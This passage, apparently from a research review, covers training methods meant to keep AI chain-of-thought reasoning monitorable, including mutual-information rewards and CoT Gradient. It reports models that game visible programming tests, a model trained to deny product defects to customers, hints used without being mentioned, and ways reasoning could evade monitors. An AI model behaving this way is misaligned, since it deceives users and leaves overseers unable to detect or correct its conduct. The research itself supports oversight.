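Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives output $i$ after that output's own chain of thought, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability it gives output $i$ across all $n$ chains of thought, and $L_i$ is the output's length. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others.

Suppose a customer asks whether a kettle has any known faults, and the model writes two responses. In one, the model reasons that the customer should know about the fault and then discloses it. In the other, it plans to reassure the customer and then denies the fault. If each output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other's, its average probability is 0.5, and each response gets a reward of $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$, treating the output as a single token. If both chains of thought said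 only "I should answer politely", each output would have the same probability after either chain of thought, and both rewards would be zero.

The reward is the same whether the model openly plans a denial or a disclosure in its chain of thought. It doesn't depend on whether the plan is good, so it gives the model no reason to leave a bad plan out.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the highest quarter of the rewards for each prompt, so that training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. They also limit how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought may change:

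$$\max_\theta\; R_{\text{MI}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{D}_{\chi^2}^{\text{cond}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\epsilon$$

$R_{\text{MI}}$ combines the capped rewards, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how differently the two respond to the same prompt and chain of thought. Without this limit, a model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning, much as an extractor can select a comma to signal a negative review. The limit makes it easier for the model to change what it writes in its chain of thought than to change how it responds to a given chain of thought.

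### What the mutual-information reward changed

One experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained with both a reward for passing visible programming tests and pressure from a monitor that read its reasoning. Its programs often failed hidden tests, and its reasoning rarely revealed this. In the table, which gives percentages, a hack is a program that games the visible tests, and the detection rate is the share of hacks that a separate monitor identified from the chain of thought.

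| | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

With the limit, undetected hacks fell from about 85 to about 17 in every 100 programs. Most of this drop came from less hacking, since undetected hacks would have fallen to about 26 even if the detection rate hadn't changed. The original model could already write a correct program if its reasoning described one, and training made such reasoning more common. Length doesn't explain the result, because the model rewarded for longer reasoning wrote about the same amount of reasoning and its hacks remained almost undetectable.

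In another experiment, a 120-billion-parameter model had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers. After training with the new reward, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, down from 55.6%, and the monitor detected 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5% before training. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of the responses about defective products to less than 2%.

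The evidence is weaker for a model trained to keep its reasoning short. On GPQA, the new training recovered 56% of the monitorability that the model had lost and kept 80% of the reduction in length. But the model had lost only about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale, and a reward for length alone was competitive with the new training in this setting.

Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on models that had not been deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor read part of a chain of thought and predicted whether the response would be safe. The method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe responses equally, by 5 to 11 points, while rewarding length lowered it. The researchers attribute part of the gain to fewer cases in which the model planned in its chain of thought to comply with a harmful request but did not comply in its answer. However,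 the measured influence of the chain of thought on the answer did not increase on these benchmarks.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a summary on the website LessWrong, stress that the method needs no labels or monitor, and so avoids training against one. This removes one incentive for concealment, but it doesn't ensure that the text contains the information a monitor needs. If $Y$ is some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, then

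$$I(O;Z\mid X)=I(Y;Z\mid X)+I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$

The first term on the right measures how much the chain of thought reveals about cheating, and the second measures how much it reveals about the rest of the program. A model could increase the total by describing its variable names in detail, without revealing any more about whether it cheats. The team's earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), therefore calls nonzero mutual information between reasoning and output necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. A monitor can also fail to extract information that is there. Anwar and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

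### Making the answer depend on the text

Jia, Benton and Easley keep the reward the same but change which parts of the computation it trains. They describe reasoning as a flow of information from the prompt $P$ to the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$. In a faithful chain of thought, the answer is predictable from the text, so $H(A\mid C)$ is low. The prompt adds almost no further information about the answer, so $I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$. Changing the text must also change the answer. When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, information goes directly from the prompt to the answer.

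They estimate the size of this bypass from gradients:

$$\text{bypass score}=\frac{G_P}{G_P+G_C+G_A}$$

where $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ measure how sensitive the model's error on the answer is to the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer itself. If they are 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.6. This covers the model's whole computation, unlike the penalty on top-layer attention that Ferreira and colleagues found models could satisfy while keeping their other computations the same.

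Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever made a rewarded answer more likely, including the direct route from the prompt. The most successful of the four remedies that Jia, Benton and Easley tested, called CoT Gradient, restricts this learning. In each linear layer of the network, it computes the output for token $t$ as

$$\mathbf{y}_t=\begin{cases}\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{W}+\mathbf{b} & \text{if } t \text{ is in the chain of thought}\\ \mathbf{x}_t\,\text{sg}(\mathbf{W})+\mathbf{b} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

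Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the layer's input for that token, and $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the layer's parameters. The operator sg leaves a value unchanged but blocks gradients from passing through it. The model's output therefore stays the same, but only the chain-of-thought positions directly change its parameters.

The first test used arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. All four remedies made the model mention them much more often, and CoT Gradient also led to many more correct answers when the hint was wrong.

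A chain of thought counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number. This test is generous because a model that follows the hint gives that number as its answer and may write it down for that reason alone. But the researchers also changed the hint's value, either in the prompt or in the chain of thought, and measured which change affected the answer more. After ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect, whereas with CoT Gradient, changing the chain of thought had at least about as much effect as changing the prompt.

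The remedies worked less well on code repair. Models were rewarded for passing visible tests, and under every method they learned to write the expected results into the program instead of fixing it. Nearly all their programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. With ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed this strategy. Three of the four remedies made the strategy much more visible there, but did not eliminate the hacking.

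Finally, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. CoT Gradient and ordinary training gave similar accuracy without hints, and the models followed wrong hints about equally often. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit mentions stayed stable, but during ordinary training the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. Leaving the chain of thought ungraded did not prevent this decline, even though the training problems contained no hints to conceal.

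### Effects of other training choices

Monitorability can also decline because models change in ways unrelated to rewards for text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect signs of this. One is how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought, since a model that needs the text less can leave more out of it. The other is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like, since more control over the text may make it easier for the model to hide its reasoning.

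OpenAI found that models reason better without text after some changes in architecture and when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better before further training. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls its measures of text-free reasoning and controllability imperfect, but concludes that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

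draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without text. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer. Such a model passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly, so it can carry out a longer series of steps before it has to write anything down. This weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning must pass through the text.

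The trend in models' control over their chain of thought is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none followed instructions about its chain of thought more than 15.4% of the time. In October, Cheng reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, had more control than any current model. A model that can control its chain of thought may not do so unprompted. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

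### The prediction about explanation losses

Research on human rationales predicts that scoring what a chain of thought says will improve the text sooner, and by more, than the process behind the answer. In Google's run, the text improved greatly by the measure that the penalty targeted, while the behavior got worse. This fits the prediction that the text would improve more, but the published figures compare only the beginning and end of training, so they don't show which changed first. OpenAI's accidental grading had no clear effect, which suggests that the prediction holds only when there is enough pressure on the text.

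The prediction also implied that the gap would narrow if the score included a test of what influenced the answer. The mutual-information reward is close to such a test, since it compares how likely an output is after different chains of thought. In the programming experiment, it both reduced hacking and made it more visible. CoT Gradient is less direct evidence for this idea, because it changes how the model learns instead of scoring the text. In code repair, it made the text more informative but left the behavior as bad as before, so a stronger connection between reasoning and answer doesn't guarantee a better answer.

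The prediction implicitly assumes that a chain of thought is informative before anyone rewards or penalizes what it says. In the hint experiments, however, Claude and R1 did not mention most of the hints they used, and outcome supervision improved this only a little. A developer who starts with such a model has less to lose by grading its reasoning, but also less reason to believe that leaving the reasoning ungraded will make it trustworthy.
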